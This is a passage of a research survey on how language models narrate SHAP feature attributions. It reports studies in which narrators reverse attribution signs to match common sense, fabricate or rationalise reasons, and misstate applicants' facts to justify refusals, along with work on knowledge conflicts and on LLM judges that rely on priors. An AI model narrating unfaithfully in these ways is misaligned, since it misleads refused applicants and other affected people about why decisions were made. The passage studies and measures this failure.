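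$$\underbrace{o + (1-o)\,e}_{\text{conflicting}} \;-\; \underbrace{(1-o)\,e}_{\text{agreeing}} \;=\; o$$

For the narrator in the bottom row, that is 40% − 5% = 35%. The calculation assumes that slips are equally likely on both kinds of feature, which may not hold if narrators describe surprising effects in vaguer language. It also needs enough conflicting features, because 8 errors in 20 give a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 64% for the error rate. Van den Bulck and colleagues recommend deliberately including counterintuitive values in evaluations, and Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues created many at once by inverting the tables.

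### A narrator that never sees the attributions

Someone still has to decide which features conflict with common sense. He and Martens relied on their own judgement. A more systematic way is to add a baseline narrator, which gets the usual prompt without the SHAP values and has to state a direction for every feature. The rows are in random order so that their position doesn't reveal their importance. A feature is conflicting if the baseline's direction differs from the one in the table, and agreeing otherwise.

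The baseline should still include each feature's value and average, because the sign often depends on whether the value is above or below average. For example, a narrator can use the common-sense link between failures and bad grades to guess that two failures lower the prediction, since two is more than usual. It also makes sense to ask the language model several times and exclude any feature for which the answer keeps changing, since the model has no clear prior there.

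The baseline's overall accuracy also shows what score a narrator can reach on a dataset without any evidence about the prediction. In the example, the baseline would score 95%, so a real narrator's score of 95% would not by itself be evidence that it had used the table.

The baseline is likely to be strong. In *LLM-Select*, Jeong (2024) gave language models only the names of the features and a description of the prediction task, and asked, for example, how important "blood pressure" is for predicting "heart failure". The features the models picked were about as useful as those selected by LASSO, a standard statistical method that learns from the data. *Exploring Large Language Models for Feature Selection* (2024) compares prompts based on data with prompts based on written descriptions of the dataset and its features. Both papers are about importance, however, and a model may correctly rate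 age as important for a loan without identifying the direction of its effect. For features such as past failures, the direction seems easier to guess than the importance, but this is an inference.

High agreement with an attribution method is therefore hard to interpret without a baseline. In *Mind the XAI Gap* (Paraschou, Arapakis and colleagues, 2025), language models saw worked examples of explanations and then ranked the features for new cases. Their rankings had a correlation of 0.92 with the reference explanations, where 1 is perfect agreement. But the task was to explain people's well-being using features such as sleep and physical activity, so some of the agreement may come from what the models already knew. Running the same prompt without the worked examples would show how much.

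The opposite control removes the feature names. Kroeger, Ley and colleagues (2023), in *In-Context Explainers*, labelled the features A to F, showed GPT-4 a few slightly altered inputs with the resulting changes in the predictive model's output, and asked which features mattered most. These labels prevent GPT-4 from using beliefs about credit or crime. Even so, in data about criminal defendants, where several features were almost equally important, it identified the top feature of a simple linear model only about 1% of the time with the basic prompt. Kroeger and colleagues attribute this to GPT-4 falling back on alphabetical order. Comparing named and unnamed versions of the same table would show how much the names affect the stated directions, although a narrative written for an applicant would still need the real names.

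### Why plausible text passes other tests

The fourth field in the extraction, the assumption, has no counterpart in the table. In the invented narrative it would be something like "Help at home keeps students on top of their work." Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues tried to judge such sentences by their *perplexity*, which measures how unlikely a language model finds a piece of text. If the model gives the successive words, or parts of words, the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, then

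$$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{-1/N}$$

A perplexity of 90 means the model was on average as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 90 equally likely continuations. With Llama-3 8B, "Exercise is unhealthy" has almost three times the perplexity of "Exercise is healthy", so unreasonable assumptions should have noticeably higher perplexity than reasonable ones.

In a controlled test, the researchers took 47 assumptions from narratives and rewrote each by hand to sound less reasonable. Perplexity rose for 42 of them and fell slightly for the other five. The largest fall was for a sentence about students' social lives, which one could plausibly argue either way.

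The results were much less clear when narrators wrote from inverted tables. The perplexity of their assumptions should have risen, but it fell in every run for Llama-3 70B and Mistral Large and did not rise consistently for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues suggest that the narrators wrote the text to sound as plausible as possible, whereas the hand-altered sentences were not written that way. In a pilot experiment of their own, He and Martens tried perplexity but dropped it because the differences were too small to interpret.

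Perplexity would not reliably detect a reversed direction even with a better language model, because it is lower for text that resembles what people usually write. A narrator that overrides the table produces a familiar sentence about students needing support at home. Reporting the positive attribution faithfully requires a more unusual sentence, which is likely to have higher perplexity. A detector based on perplexity would therefore tend to flag the faithful narrative and miss the override.

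Comparing narratives with human writing is also a weak way to detect a reversed direction. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how close the generated narratives were to human-written ones for the same predictions. The similarity was about 0.92 for ordinary narratives. Inverting the tables lowered it by only 0.001 to 0.011, because the texts still discussed the same features in mostly the same words. A single reversed sign would presumably lower the similarity even less.

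### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask a language model to grade a text directly, instead of only extracting its claims. The grading model might share the narrator's assumptions about how a feature affects the prediction. If it sees only the narrative, it can assess only whether the text sounds plausible, and a direction reversed to match common sense will sound plausible. Showing it the table as well creates the same conflict between the table and common sense that led to the narrator's error.

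The closest evidence comes from a critic model that He and Martens added to some of their systems. It read each narrative without the table and suggested ways to make it more coherent. They report that it sometimes suggested reversing a feature's influence to fit common sense. However, the example of harmful advice they print is milder. The critic suggested moving a sentence to group all the favourable factors together, which could disturb the ranking.

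In other cases the critic handled surprising directions well. It approved a narrative that acknowledged a counterintuitive effect of family support. It also suggested adding "paradoxically" to a sentence about a 29-year-old patient whose below-average age had slightly raised the predicted risk of diabetes. So the critic did identify surprising directions, but its advice on them varied, and He and Martens don't report how often it proposed a reversal.

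This also tested a critic looking for coherence rather than a judge grading faithfulness. A direct test would give a judge the table and pairs of narratives that differ only in the direction of one feature, then ask which narrative in each pair is more faithful. Half the pairs would concern counterintuitive features and half ordinary ones. A judge that shares the narrator's prior would choose the wrong narrative more often for the counterintuitive features. Without results from such a test, it is safer to use the language model only to read the narrative and to compare it with the table using ordinary code.

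## How often narrators reverse the direction

On ordinary attribution tables, the better language models get between about 1% and 6% of the directions wrong. Small models do much worse, and all models do worse on features that contradict common sense. Most of the figures come from three studies by one group at the University of Antwerp. The studies share a co-author, David Martens, and use similar prompts and the same basic method of extracting signs from text.

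### Inverted tables

The earliest experiment dates from December 2024, and newer models have since replaced all four of its narrators. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues took 20 cases from each of three datasets, on football matches, German loans and students, and had every narrator explain all 60. They then inverted the attribution tables and had the narrators explain the cases again. To invert a table, they kept the size of the attribution in each row, reversed the order of the features and flipped every feature's sign. Each feature kept its own value, average and description.

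For an invented student with a 90% predicted chance of passing, the inversion would look like this:

| Row | Original table | Inverted table |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No past failures: +0.12 | Long study time: −0.12 |
| 2 | Few absences: +0.06 | Seldom goes out: −0.06 |
| 3 | Seldom goes out: +0.04 | Few absences: −0.04 |
| 4 | Long study time: +0.02 | No past failures: −0.02 |

A narrator that follows the inverted table has to write that a clean record slightly hurt this student's chances. The researchers compared the narratives with the *original* tables, so a narrator that followed the inverted ones would score close to zero. Each match is a sign that the narrator reversed the direction it was given.

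| Narrator | Signs wrong on ordinary tables | Signs turned back on inverted tables |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.3–1.7% | 28.8–31.2% |
| Llama-3 70B | 3.8% | 30.8–31.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.2–1.7% | 23.7–26.7% |
| Mistral Large (2024) | 0.4–1.7% | 15.0–17.5% |
| Human writers | 2.5–2.9% | not tested |

The ranges cover four repetitions. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues expected about 4% of the original signs to reappear, because the narrators got up to 4% of the signs wrong on ordinary tables, and a wrong sign on an inverted table is the original one. Between 15% and 31% reappeared. Subtracting each narrator's ordinary error rate leaves an override rate of about 15% for Mistral Large and between 24% and 29% for the other three narrators.

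The human writers were members of the research team and worked from the ordinary tables, with nearly the same instructions as the models. Their sign accuracy was about 97%, no better than the models', and only 94% on the student data. They did not write from the inverted tables, so it is unknown whether people would also restore the original signs.

The narrators departed from the inverted tables mostly on direction. They still got about 98% of the feature values right and followed the reversed order of importance almost completely, with only 1% to 6% of the ranks matching the original table, so they had not simply lost track of the inverted tables. A narrator that ignored the table and wrote what it expected should have restored some of the original ranks too, unless it had no expectations about importance.

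How often narrators reversed the direction also depended on the feature. In the 320 narratives about students, pooled over narrators and repetitions, the narrators restored the original sign most often for past failures. This fits the idea that a prior is responsible, since it is hard to see why failing classes would help a student pass. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues also note that the changes went in an intuitive direction, for example that going out too often is bad for grades. This is weaker evidence than the differences between features, because a reversed sign can only return to the original, which was usually the intuitive one.

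The reversal rates of 15% to 31% probably understate how often these narrators reverse an attribution that contradicts common sense. Many of the inverted signs are plausible, since a busy social life, for example, could help or hurt a student. And where the original attribution was already counterintuitive, inverting it made it agree with common sense, so the narrator had no reason to change it. The rates could also be too high, because the extractor may have assigned the expected direction to vague sentences.

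A bigger problem for the interpretation is that the rest of the prompt stayed the same, including the predicted probability. In the invented example, all four attributions are now negative, but the prompt still gives the student a 90% chance of passing. The narrator has to explain a very likely pass with four reasons for failing. Turning a sign back makes the text agree with both common sense and the prediction. The stated prediction should affect past failures about as much as other features, so the differences between features favour the prior, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Flipping one small attribution at a time would have come closer to separating them, because the table as a whole would still have supported the prediction.

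### Errors on ordinary tables

Real tables contain fewer surprises than inverted ones. He and Martens examined the errors in narratives of real tables, using 20 cases from each of five datasets. DeepSeek-V3-0324 explained the 100 cases four times, and they kept the worst of the four sets to leave room for improvement in later experiments. In this set, 31 narratives contained at least one error in a rank, sign or value. The accuracies for each dataset imply that 17 of the 400 signs were wrong: seven in the student data, five in the stroke data, three in the football data, and one each in the diabetes and German Credit data.

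He and Martens then assigned each of the 31 narratives to one main cause. One cause is "counterintuitive feature influence", which they define as the narrator's tendency to disregard a surprising attribution and follow common sense, as with the student without family support. They show the number of cases only in a bar chart, but they describe random generation errors as the biggest problem in this set and counterintuitive features as the other major one. If random errors were the larger group, counterintuitive features can account for at most 15 of the 31 narratives, which came from a deliberately poor set of 100.

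The division between the two groups is also subjective, because it depends on which attributions He and Martens found surprising. A reader who knew more about Portuguese schools might have put some narratives in the other group.

In a later experiment, five other models wrote first drafts for the same 100 cases. Sign accuracy was 98.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 98.0% for GPT-5, 96.8% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, 92.8% for Mistral Medium 3.1 and 92.0% for Llama 3.3 70B. These figures are only roughly comparable, because each model also extracted the signs from its own narratives. He and Martens did not sort the errors in these drafts by cause.

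### An audit of refusals

The largest study is the audit that Van den Bulck and colleagues published in November 2026. It covers four datasets with 100 people each, and everyone in the sample received an adverse decision. The German Credit applicants were refused a loan. The other decisions are hypothetical: employees in Saudi Arabia whom the model expected to leave missed a promotion, Portuguese students at risk of failing had to take remedial classes, and applicants whom the model expected to fail the bar exam were rejected by a law school. Five narrators explained each decision using the three most important features. Their sign accuracy was:

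| Narrator | German Credit | Saudi employees | Students | Law school | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.0% | 99.3% | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 98.0% | 91.7% | 95.3% | 94.4% |
| Mistral Large (2025) | 81.0% | 92.3% | 88.0% | 97.3% | 89.7% |
| Ministral 14B | 67.8% | 71.7% | 72.1% | 92.8% | 76.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.5% | 64.0% | 71.0% | 89.2% | 71.2% |

Van den Bulck and colleagues conclude that faithfulness tracks a model's price much more closely than its release date. Ministral 14B came out in December 2025, eight months after GPT-4.1, and made about four times as many sign errors. Every narrator got at least 90% of the feature values right on every dataset, so even the small models copied the facts about a person fairly well, but they often gave the wrong direction for the effect of those facts.

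A few feature values caused a large share of the errors. In the Saudi data, having one to five years of work experience always counted in the employee's favour. GPT-4o mini got the direction wrong for 37 of the 39 employees with that much experience, reasoning that more experience "correlates with stability and commitment". These 37 errors were about a third of its sign errors on that dataset. In the German Credit data, the three favourable values with misleading labels account for 43% of the sign errors. GPT-4o mini never got them right, and even Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 were right only 80% to 94% of the time.

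The overall percentages therefore depend heavily on who is in the sample. With fewer employees in the one-to-five-year group, GPT-4o mini would have scored noticeably better without being any more faithful. The 37 errors are also closer to one mistaken assumption repeated 37 times than to 37 independent observations. A bank or school that wants to know how a narrator will do on its own data would probably learn more from the results for individual feature values than from the average.

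### Common sense or a reason for the refusal

In 86% of the sign errors, the narrator presents a favourable feature as a reason for the adverse decision. The smaller models did this with 51% to 59% of the favourable features, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 did it with 3%. These rates and the total number of errors imply that about 40% of the top features were favourable, so if the errors had fallen evenly, only about 40% of them would have been of this kind. This imbalance is a reason not to count all of the errors as overrides by a prior.

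A prior could produce this imbalance if favourable features contradicted common sense much more often than unfavourable ones did. Another explanation is that the narrator has to explain a refusal, and favourable features don't help explain it. The prompt opens with the adverse decision and a request for a narrative "explaining why" it was made. Although a later instruction is to describe how each of the three features contributed, in either direction, a small model may give more weight to the opening request.

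The two explanations make different predictions for a refused applicant:

| | Attribution agrees with common sense | Attribution contradicts common sense |
|---|---|---|
| **Favourable feature** | Reversal only if the narrator is justifying the refusal | Reversal under both explanations |
| **Unfavourable feature** | No reversal under either explanation | Reversal only if a prior overrides the table |

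The experience feature and the "critical" credit history both belong in the top right cell. GPT-4o mini's remark about stability and commitment suggests a prior, but a model trying to justify the decision could also write it. So the audit's clearest examples of overrides can't show which explanation is correct.

The best evidence for justification is in the top left cell. For 33% of the students, all three top features pushed towards passing. Ministral 14B and Mistral Large presented some of these favourable features as risks. For example, students who had never failed a class read that "your record shows you've faced challenges in the past". Common sense can't explain this, because a clean record is an obvious advantage, and the attribution table also showed it as one.

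A student with three favourable top features could still end up in remedial classes because a predicted 10% chance of failing was enough for an adverse decision. The threshold was set this low so that the sample would contain enough adverse cases to analyse. A student with an 88% chance of passing, for example, would have been assigned to remedial classes. Van den Bulck and colleagues write that the language model invents a reason when nothing in the prompt seems to support the outcome. But the prompt contained both the student's predicted probability and the threshold. An honest narrative could have explained that the student's strongest features were all favourable and that the school (in this hypothetical case) assigns students to remedial classes even at a low risk.

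Evidence for the bottom right cell would be a case where a refused applicant's house counted against them, as property often does in the German data, but the narrator called it an advantage. The 14% of errors that do not turn a favourable feature into a reason for refusal may include such cases. The audit doesn't report how many of these errors involve counterintuitive features, so some could be random.

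Comparing the studies also hints that the refusals, or the questions about them, may have led to more sign errors. On the German Credit data, where half of the sampled applicants were good credit risks, the four narrators of 2024 got between 98% and 100% of the signs right, and DeepSeek got all but one of 80. In the audit, where everyone had been refused, the newer version of Mistral Large got only 81% right, compared with 98.8% for its 2024 predecessor on the German Credit data. The comparison is loose because the studies also used different prompts, applicants and numbers of features, but it is hard to see why those differences alone would make a newer version so much worse at copying signs.

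The sign convention could also contribute. In the audit's prompt, a positive SHAP value pushed towards the adverse outcome, so every favourable feature had a minus sign. A small model that treats a minus sign as unfavourable would make the common error of describing favourable features as unfavourable. It should also tend to describe unfavourable features as favourable, which happened much less often, though that would be odd in a letter about a refusal. Van den Bulck and colleagues used a single prompt template, so this possibility remains open.

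Raising the decision threshold in the prompt from 10% to 50% would make the student's adverse decision favourable without changing the attribution table, the profile or the predicted probability. If the narrator reverses a feature only when the decision is adverse, the decision is causing the reversal. A prior is the more likely cause if the reversal occurs under both thresholds. Reversing the sign convention in half of the prompts would test whether the convention is responsible, with almost no extra work.

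Until someone runs such a test, the audit is good evidence that small narrators often contradict the table, but weaker evidence about why. Both causes probably contribute. The prior seems necessary to explain why particular values, such as one to five years of experience, fail almost every time, and justification to explain the results for students with clean records.

### Evidence from other groups

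There is little independent evidence. In *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, Pratama and Tseng (2026) described a credit-scoring system that combines SHAP values with those of LIME, another attribution method, and has a small language model explain the result. The language model was Microsoft's Phi-2, which has 2.7 billion parameters. They checked one narrative in detail. The applicant was 34, rented a home, earned $92,000 a year and wanted to borrow the same amount for a business venture. The predictive model gave a 94% chance of default.

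Phi-2 wrote that the applicant's age, income and venture plans all increased the risk, but according to the attributions, all three lowered it. The narrative also left out the size of the loan, which was by far the most important feature and the obvious reason for concern, since the applicant asked to borrow a full year's income. Of the four directions that Pratama and Tseng could check, only the one for renting was right.

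Pratama and Tseng attribute the reversals to Phi-2's priors, which they describe as beliefs that high income is good, venture lending is speculative and young borrowers are risky. This explanation fits the venture reversal but not the income one, because the attribution already counted the applicant's income in their favor and Phi-2 reversed it anyway. The explanation is also doubtful for age, which they report was not among the four attributions in the prompt, so Phi-2 had no direction to override and must have guessed.

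All three errors would make more sense if the narrator was generating reasons to call the applicant high-risk, since the prompt also contained the label "HIGH", or if the model was too weak to use the signs at all. Pratama and Tseng say that one narrative can't establish a rate. The narrative does confirm that such reversals also happen outside Antwerp, with a different dataset, prompt and attribution method.

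*Who Are You Explaining To?* (Musicco, Danese and colleagues, 2026) reports another independent case. In its system, one language model reviews narratives written by another, and the reviewer detected a reversed SHAP direction in a text written for a patient about stroke risk. This is a single example, chosen to show that the reviewer works, so it doesn't indicate how often such reversals happen.

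None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most capable narrator in the Antwerp audit, reversed only 1.4% of directions. The best current models probably reverse fewer on average, though this is an extrapolation. Almost all of Sonnet's errors were the same kind the small models made, presenting a favourable feature as a reason for refusal. A stronger narrator could have a near-perfect average and still get one misleading label wrong for every applicant who has it.

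### The right direction with an invented reason

All these figures count reversed signs. They leave out rationalisation, because sign accuracy treats a surprising direction with a made-up reason as correct.

Narrators may rationalise a false sign more often than they reverse it. In the inverted tables, where the researchers had flipped every sign, the narrators turned back at most 31% of the signs and kept the rest. The prompt asked for a short suggestion of why each feature could have contributed as it did. Not every flipped sign needed a far-fetched explanation, and a narrator could leave the reason out, but a reader of these 60 texts would still have found many fluent reasons for effects that the predictive model never had. Perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is, did not reliably detect them.

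This complicates the ranking of the narrators. Mistral Large reversed the fewest signs in 2024, so it was the most faithful to the table it received but also passed on the most false directions. When a narrator reversed a sign, the reader got the real attribution's direction. This was a lucky result of the experiment's design, and nobody should rely on it, but it shows that following the table protects the reader only if the table is right.

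He and Martens give an example from ordinary data. One student had no absences, and the attribution for this was slightly negative. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept the direction and suggested that the student's perfect attendance "may signal other unmeasured factors". The model that reviewed the text for coherence flagged the sentence as convoluted and suggested a replacement, which stated that the predictive model "associates zero absences with other unmeasured risk factors". This presented a guess as a finding about the random forest, though the table supported neither version. Both versions had the correct sign, so a check of signs would have passed them.

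A narrator can also make a surprising direction more believable without inventing anything. In one narrative from the audit, Claude Sonnet 4.6 told a refused borrower that a "critical" credit history had counted in their favour, and pointed out that over 40% of approved applicants had the same kind of history, a figure given in the prompt. The figure doesn't explain why such a history would make someone a safer borrower (the real explanation is the wrong label), but it is true and gives the borrower some reason to believe a statement that otherwise sounds like a mistake. The prompts in the other two Antwerp studies gave only each feature's average over the whole dataset, which is less helpful.

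Narrators also invent reasons for effects whose direction they get wrong. GPT-4o mini's comment about experience and stability explained an effect that the table contradicted. In the same dataset, it sometimes misstated the facts too. For employees who had job offers from other companies, it wrote that they "have had limited external offers" and that this might suggest a lack of confidence in their current role. GPT-4o mini replaced the employee's real value with the most common one among accepted employees in 6 of 38 cases, and in 20 of 38 when the prompt left out protected attributes such as gender and age.

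Van den Bulck and colleagues see this as bending the facts to justify the decision, but describing a refused employee as similar to the accepted ones doesn't seem to justify a refusal. The prompt listed the distribution among accepted employees right next to each person's own value, so GPT-4o mini may have copied the wrong figure and then rationalised the error with the remark about confidence.

No study has counted how often narrators rationalise. The audit's extractor collected features, signs, ranks and values but no reasons. He and Martens had their extractor collect the reasons but did not score them. To count rationalisations, someone would have to compare each reason with the data, for instance by checking whether students without absences did fail more often and whether they differed in other ways. That is much slower than comparing a plus sign with a minus sign, and many reasons,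 such as a lack of confidence in one's job, could not be checked because the dataset would contain no information about them.

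## Why a prior can beat the evidence in the prompt

A narrator that reads a positive attribution for missing family support could address whether a lack of support helps students or whether it raised this student's score in the random forest. Only the second question belongs in the narrative, and its answer is in the table. But people write about the first far more often, and someone who thought carefully about it could reasonably reach a conclusion that conflicts with the table.

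### Reasonable doubt about the wrong question

Suppose the narrator starts with odds of 9 to 1 that a lack of support harms students, and then reads the positive attribution. This is some evidence that a lack of support helps, but not very strong evidence. As the example of the struggling students showed, a model can credit missing support just because families help the students who need it. Say a positive attribution is four times as likely if the lack of support helps as it is if the lack of support harms. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the strength of the evidence:

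$$\frac{P(\text{harms}\mid +)}{P(\text{helps}\mid +)} = \frac{9}{1}\times\frac{1}{4} = \frac{9}{4}$$

Taking the table into account lowers the narrator's probability of harm from 90% to 9/13, or about 69%, so harm is still the more likely outcome. The evidence against harm would have to be stronger than 9 to 1 to make it the less likely one.

This is a sensible belief about students, but it has no bearing on what the forest did. The table reports the forest's attribution directly, so even a strong prior would hardly matter. If the forest probably learned what most people believe, the odds should start at 9 to 1 against a positive attribution here too. But if such tables had a wrong sign once in a thousand entries, a plus sign would be 999 times as likely when the attribution was positive as when it was negative. The odds would then be 999 to 9, or 111 to 1, that the attribution was positive.

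The narrator's job is closer to a clerk's than a doctor's. A doctor who sees a surprising blood test may well doubt it and order another, but a clerk typing the result into the patient's file shouldn't replace it with a more likely number.

In experiments on factual questions, language models behave a little as if they calculated these odds, though they may not calculate anything like them. They are more likely to follow the prompt when they are less confident in their own answer and when the prompt's claim is more plausible.

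### Conflicts over single facts

Most of this research concerns *knowledge conflicts*, in which a language model's prompt contradicts something the model learned in training. In a typical experiment, researchers ask the model a factual question and give it a passage that contains a false answer.

In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) made false passages by swapping names. They replaced Germany with Taiwan in a passage about the First World War, so that it read that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917. When asked whom the United States fought, the model still answered Germany. They counted only questions the model had answered correctly with the original passage.

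Their main model was Google's T5. A version trained on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine, gave the memorised answer up to 20% of the time. A version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. Reliance on memory grew with model size, from under 15% of answers in the smallest version to at least 50% in the largest. These shares are for questions like those in the training data, and they count only answers that came from either memory or the altered passage. Training with passages that were less relevant also increased the reliance on memory, presumably because the model learned to answer without them.

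In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) suspected that language models looked stubborn in these results because the passages were hard to trust. If a text calls London the capital of the United States but then mentions the Washington Monument, there is good reason to doubt it. So they had ChatGPT write fluent passages from scratch in support of the false answers. When the prompt contained two such passages and none supporting the model's own answer, ChatGPT kept its answer only 3.7% of the time and GPT-4 8.9% of the time, excluding cases where the models were uncertain. With one passage supporting each answer, these figures rose to 43.0% and 65.4%.

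Xie and colleagues read 50 of the cases in which a model kept its answer even when given a fluent false passage. Most involved common sense that was hard to override, or a passage that didn't directly contradict the model's answer. A narrator's priors about features are largely this kind of hard-to-override common sense.

The amount of support given for the opposing answer also affected ChatGPT's choice. When ChatGPT saw a passage supporting its own answer next to one supporting the opposing answer, it chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time. This fell to 18.8% when the researchers cut the opposing passage down to the bare answer. Cutting the passage for ChatGPT's own answer in the same way made almost no difference.

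An attribution of +0.07 is a bare answer in this sense, because the table gives no argument for its direction. Other parts of the prompt, such as the feature's description or the bank's refusal of the loan, may seem to support the prior. This could help explain why a model sometimes follows its prior instead of a single number, but it is an inference from questions about topics such as capitals and film producers.

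*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) varied how wrong the document was. In one example, GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, was 20 mg. It accepted the 30 mg given in the correct document and the 45 mg given in an altered one, but when the document gave 300 mg or 3 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

The dataset has 1,294 questions. When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. Both models followed the document less often the further it was from the truth. For every ten-point rise in the probability that a model assigned to its own answer, the chance that it followed the document also fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

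Trusting a strong prior over the prompt is roughly what someone weighing the odds would do, and it is useful when documents may contain mistakes. For example, nobody should trust a web page that recommends 300 mg of olanzapine, which is far too high a dose. But it is the wrong habit for a model that is explaining feature attributions, because the model must report surprising attributions as faithfully as expected ones.

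Wu and colleagues also found that adding four more documents to the prompt reduced the share of cases in which GPT-4o followed the false one from 58% to 38%. A narration prompt surrounds each attribution with other rows, averages, descriptions and instructions. It is unknown whether this extra text reduces the influence of the attribution's sign in the same way.

### Measuring the pull of a prompt

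*Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues, 2024) looks at the probabilities behind a model's answers, because counting answers doesn't show how close each decision was. Its opening example gives a model the sentence "Harry hugged Voldemort" and asks how friendly the two are. A model that has learned about their rivalry will probably draw on it. If Susie hugs Alia instead, the model has little except the sentence to go on.

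Their *persuasion score* measures how far a text $c$ moves a model's answers to a question $q$:

$$\psi(c,q)=\sum_a p(a\mid c,q)\,\log\frac{p(a\mid c,q)}{p(a\mid q)}$$

The sum runs over all possible answers $a$. The score is zero if the text leaves the answer probabilities unchanged, and it grows as they change more. A question's *susceptibility score* is the average persuasion score over many texts, so it measures how easily text in general can change the answer.

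In the example with the odds, the probability that the narrator writes "lowered" might be 90% without the attribution and 69% with it, which gives the attribution a persuasion score of 0.16. If the attribution reduced the probability to 1%, the score would be 2.2. So an attribution can have a real effect on the narrator even when the narrator is still more likely to write the word that contradicts it.

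However, the score ignores the direction of the change. A text that moved "lowered" from 90% to 99% would score 0.07, even though it made the error more likely. *How Persuasive is Your Context?* (Nguyen, Du and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a score for how far a text moves the answers toward a chosen target. For a narrator, the target would be the direction in the table.

Du and colleagues tested how easily a prompt could change the open model Pythia's answers on 122 topics, such as official languages, using both real and invented names. With open-ended questions, the 6.9-billion-parameter version's answers were significantly harder to change for real names than for invented ones on 73 of the topics. Susceptibility to the prompt also tended to fall as a name and its answer appeared together more often in the training data, but the correlation was weak (−0.23).

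If features work the same way, narrators should override the attributions most often for the connections that are most common in their training data, such as the one between failing classes and failing exams. The results from the inverted tables fit this, since narrators restored the original sign most often for past failures. But nobody has compared override rates with how often a feature and an outcome appear together in training data.

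### What the prompt asks for

The better recent models almost always follow a lone false statement in the prompt. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models 450 factual questions, each with one sentence that asserted a false answer. In another condition, the models first answered from memory and then saw the false statement in the next turn. On 100 of the questions, the prompt told the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge because the document might contain errors. The table shows how often each model followed the false statement.

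| Model | Statement alone | After giving its own answer | Told to use only the document | Told to use its own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.1% | 85.1% | 100% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 84.0% | 100% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97.6% | 96.0% | 100% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84.7% | 72.5% | 100% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.0% | 53.4% | 100% | 70.8% |

The last two columns leave out answers that matched neither the document nor the model's memory. When those answers are included, the models followed the false statement in about 5% to 63% of cases when told to use their own knowledge. Either way, the instruction had a larger effect than anything else in the experiment, even though the false statement did not change.

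In some conditions, a model's knowledge of the answer still affected how often it followed the false statement. After giving its own answer, Llama followed the false statement 84.6% of the time for obscure subjects and 53.8% for famous ones. In a test where the prompt only reminded Llama of its earlier answer, it followed the false statement 83.0% of the time if that answer had been wrong and 56.6% if it had been right. The priors behind overrides are also often right about the world, which may make them harder to displace.

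Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepts almost any false claim about who directed a film, but in the audit of refusals it still sometimes reversed the sign of values with misleading labels.

The narration prompt may explain why the model's prior can beat the evidence. It asks for each feature's direction, which is in the table, and for a reason, which has to come from stored knowledge. The prompt thus combines the two instructions that Jeripity Venkata tested separately. Even a mild invitation to use stored knowledge can weaken a model's reliance on the evidence it is given. Wu and colleagues found that GPT-4 followed documents less when the prompt allowed it to use "reasonable judgment", especially where it was confident of its own answer.

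A narrator asked for a reason doesn't have to reverse a sign, because it can also rationalise the surprising direction. Narrators did keep most of the signs in the inverted tables. But some directions are harder to justify than others. If narrators tend to reverse the signs that are hard to justify, that would also explain why they restored the sign of past failures most often.

Sentence order could add to this. Once a narrator has written that help at home keeps students on track, the next sentence has to fit that remark as well as the table. In Jeripity Venkata's experiment, DeepSeek followed the false statement 96% of the time when it stood alone, but only 53% when DeepSeek's own answer was already in the conversation. No experiment has tested these explanations on narratives. The obvious test would be to remove the request for reasons, which the inverted-table experiment kept in every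 prompt, and see whether the errors on counterintuitive features fall.

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, give better evidence that the kind of task makes a difference. They first worked out what each model believed about a question, then prepared passages that agreed with the belief, contradicted it plausibly or contradicted it absurdly. In one absurd passage, the grooves on Mars's moon Phobos came from a witch's dance party. They then built several tasks around these passages.

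When a model only had to copy out the sentence with the answer, it hardly mattered whether the passage contradicted the model's belief. When the models had to answer from the passage alone but couldn't just copy, they all did worse if the passage contradicted their beliefs. GPT-5.2's accuracy was about 31 points lower with absurd passages than with agreeing ones. When the models had to use their own knowledge instead, contradictory passages made them less accurate. GPT-5.2's accuracy was 89.2% with agreeing passages, 71.8% with absurd ones and 33.7% with plausible contradictions.

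The two studies used quite different tasks, which may explain why the 31-point drop seems to contradict Jeripity Venkata, whose models followed the document every time when told to. Those models had to pick a name out of a single sentence. The models that Sun and colleagues tested had to interpret a passage, write an explanation and then choose among four options, which gives stored knowledge more chances to influence the answer. The passages were also stranger. If so, stored knowledge is unlikely to distort a description that copies rows from the attribution table, but more likely to distort a narrative that interprets and explains them.

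Sun and colleagues also describe an error that looks very much like an override. They had GPT-4o judge whether answers agreed with a reference answer. One question was whether you can treat a toothache at home, and the passage recommended sandpaper and motor oil. The reference answer was yes, and the answer under review repeated the passage, including the claim that home treatment works. GPT-4o marked it as incorrect because the advice was dangerous and wrong. It had judged the advice itself, when its task was to compare the two answers.

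Sun and colleagues then checked 50 of these judgements by hand. Agreement was 0.79 between GPT-4o and a human and 0.90 between two humans, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Stored knowledge may not explain all of the difference, but when they read the disagreements, they found that GPT-4o tended to rely on it.

### Conflicts over relations

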